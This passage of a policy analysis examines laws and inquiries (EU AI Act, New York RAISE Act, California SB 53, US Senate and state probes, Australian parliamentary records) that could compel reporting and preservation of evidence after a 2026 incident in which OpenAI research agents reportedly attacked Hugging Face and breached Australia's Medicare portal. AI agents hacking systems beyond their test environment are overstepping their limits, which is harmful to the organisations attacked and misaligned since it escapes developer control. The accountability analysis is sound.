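A law can require a developer to report an incident, preserve the evidence, admit an outside investigator or undergo regular audits. These duties are easy to confuse. A report to the government may repeat the developer's mistakes, and an audit of general safeguards may not cover a particular incident.

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities the strongest powers of compulsion among the laws discussed here. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and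 request access, including to source code (Article 92). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving misleading answers (Article 101).

Under the EU AI Act, an incident does not automatically lead to an outside investigation, and Article 55 does not require developers to stop deleting records. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act commits its signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. The strictest preservation rule is in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems may not alter them in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes until they have informed the authorities. A similar rule for general-purpose models would have been useful in July, when OpenAI was wiping machines.

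It is also unclear how much of the Hugging Face attack the Act covers. Its definition of a serious incident focuses on deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Article 2 excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this exempts its unreleased research model, and the Commission could reply that the agents caused the damage outside the test.

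New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after determining that one has occurred. That is much shorter than the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to notify Services Australia of a breach, though a breach of that kind may not meet the law's definition of a safety incident. The Act does not require an outside investigation of the incident or specifically require developers to freeze the evidence.

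California's SB 53 law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Two other state bills, as introduced in 2025, proposed outside checks but did not provide for outside investigations of incidents. SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

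Legislators later amended both bills, so anyone relying on them needs the current text, as does anyone relying on Illinois's SB 315. A reviewer should check each text for a duty to preserve records from the moment of discovery, an investigator the developer does not choose, and a right to inspect the records of a particular incident. A periodic audit requirement alone provides none of these.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment, not a law, signed by the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it calls for internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the findings. These outside assessments are audits of safeguards rather than investigations of incidents.

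Desai objected that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but she is right about the gaps. A developer could satisfy the accord by hiring the firm that designed its controls. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies that are only "morally bound" can decide to stop being so.

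### The American inquiries

On 30 July, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the White House to open an independent investigation, with outside auditors, of the Hugging Face attack, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. So far, Congress and the states have been more active than the White House in questioning OpenAI about the attack.

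Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and requested a wide range of documents. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had "redacted many important details". ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate requests from both parties. Companies do not have to answer such letters without a subpoena, though ignoring them can be embarrassing.

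Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, and several senators agreed. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress, and gain the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Hawley will then lose the chair, and the new majority will decide whether to pursue his questions, which it may well want to do. Dozens of public interest groups asked Congress over the summer to investigate, and FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* suggested that Democrats would be more receptive than Republicans.

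California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an inquiry that extends beyond the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued OpenAI in November. The lawsuit gives California more ways to obtain documents and question witnesses, but its purpose is to establish whether OpenAI broke the law. If the case settles, much of the technical evidence may remain confidential.

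Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware). If the court agrees, OpenAI would have to accept outside overseers whom it could not dismiss at will, but their oversight of new work would not explain what happened in July.

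The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also conducting an inquiry. It can compel documents and testimony through civil investigative demands, and the law generally requires it to keep what it receives confidential. Its staff could therefore learn a great deal about these incidents, but readers of OpenAI's report might never be able to compare the report with that evidence.

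### What the Australian record shows

The Australian inquiries have produced the best public record of how a developer notified a victim. A senator's request led the government to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Together with the dates that officials and OpenAI had already given, they make it possible to see where the time went between the Medicare breach and its announcement:

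| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's retrospective review found and documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI prepared its notification |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from Services Australia's inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government prepared its announcement |

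OpenAI may have finished documenting the breach before 12 August, which would make the first period shorter and the second longer. Either way, OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of the delay. Its email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday in Canberra, which was Wednesday morning in San Francisco. Information Age found that nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily inbox check on Friday afternoon. Staff began testing the vulnerability on Monday. The messages also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

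Information Age's earlier report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dated the breach to 18 June. Time zones also explain this discrepancy, because the agent got in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, which was the evening of 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on AI in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that the company should have notified the victims much sooner and said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Wanting more facts is a plausible reason for the delay, since the company was reviewing billions of runs, but it does not explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently did not mention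 the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. OpenAI had known about it for weeks by then, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian's findings.

A member of parliament asked Kwon whether staff had used AI to write the notification. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Days later, the Guardian reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text. The mistake was minor, but it shows why an inquiry should ask for documents as well as testimony, since even an honest witness may not know the answer.

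The tabled messages are good evidence because officials wrote them at the time, for their own use. But they concern the notification, not what the agent did on the server. The rapid review's findings are still unpublished, so the public knows less about which files the agent opened than about who read OpenAI's email. The government also announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, and has been considering whether the breach broke Australian law. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, including mandatory incident reporting, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

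### The costs of compulsion

People say less when their answers can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. OpenAI's researchers gave METR useful background on the agents' training and earlier behaviour, but if an attorney general's staff had been asking, the company's lawyers would probably have prepared every answer. The NTSB reduces this problem by leaving blame and liability to others. An AI board could do the same, as long as any protection it offered did not cover lying or destroying records, and prosecutors and victims could still gather their own evidence.

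Official inquiries also tend to be slow. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to report on Microsoft, and the NTSB often needs one to two years for a major accident. METR, by contrast, published its findings on the Hugging Face attack four weeks after signing its agreement. Delay matters more for AI because the developer may replace the model and change its safeguards several times before a final report appears. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report of the basic facts within about a month, and it would be sensible to require the same for AI incidents.

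The power to compel evidence also does not guarantee that the findings will be published. METR had to accept redactions, but its report contains far more about the agents' behaviour than the Australian recommendations do about the Medicare breach. A law that compels evidence should therefore also require a public factual report and define what the authority may leave out.

Lack of expertise is the hardest constraint to remove quickly. A new agency would compete for staff with companies that can pay much more, and it would need enough computing power to read millions of transcripts. Arnold and Llerena suggest that it work with outside experts such as METR. This would also make METR depend less on developers' goodwill, but the agency would have to check whether the experts still hoped for access to the company for other work.

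Most of these drawbacks come from compelled testimony and long investigations, not from preserving evidence. An order to stop deleting records and copy the affected systems does not make staff less candid, reveals nothing to the public and takes little specialist knowledge to issue. Complying costs money and can delay repairs, so an authority would have to allow for emergencies. Even so, this is the first power a government should create. If an agency had been able to issue such an order on 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders would have had to copy the compromised machines before wiping them or explain why they could not.
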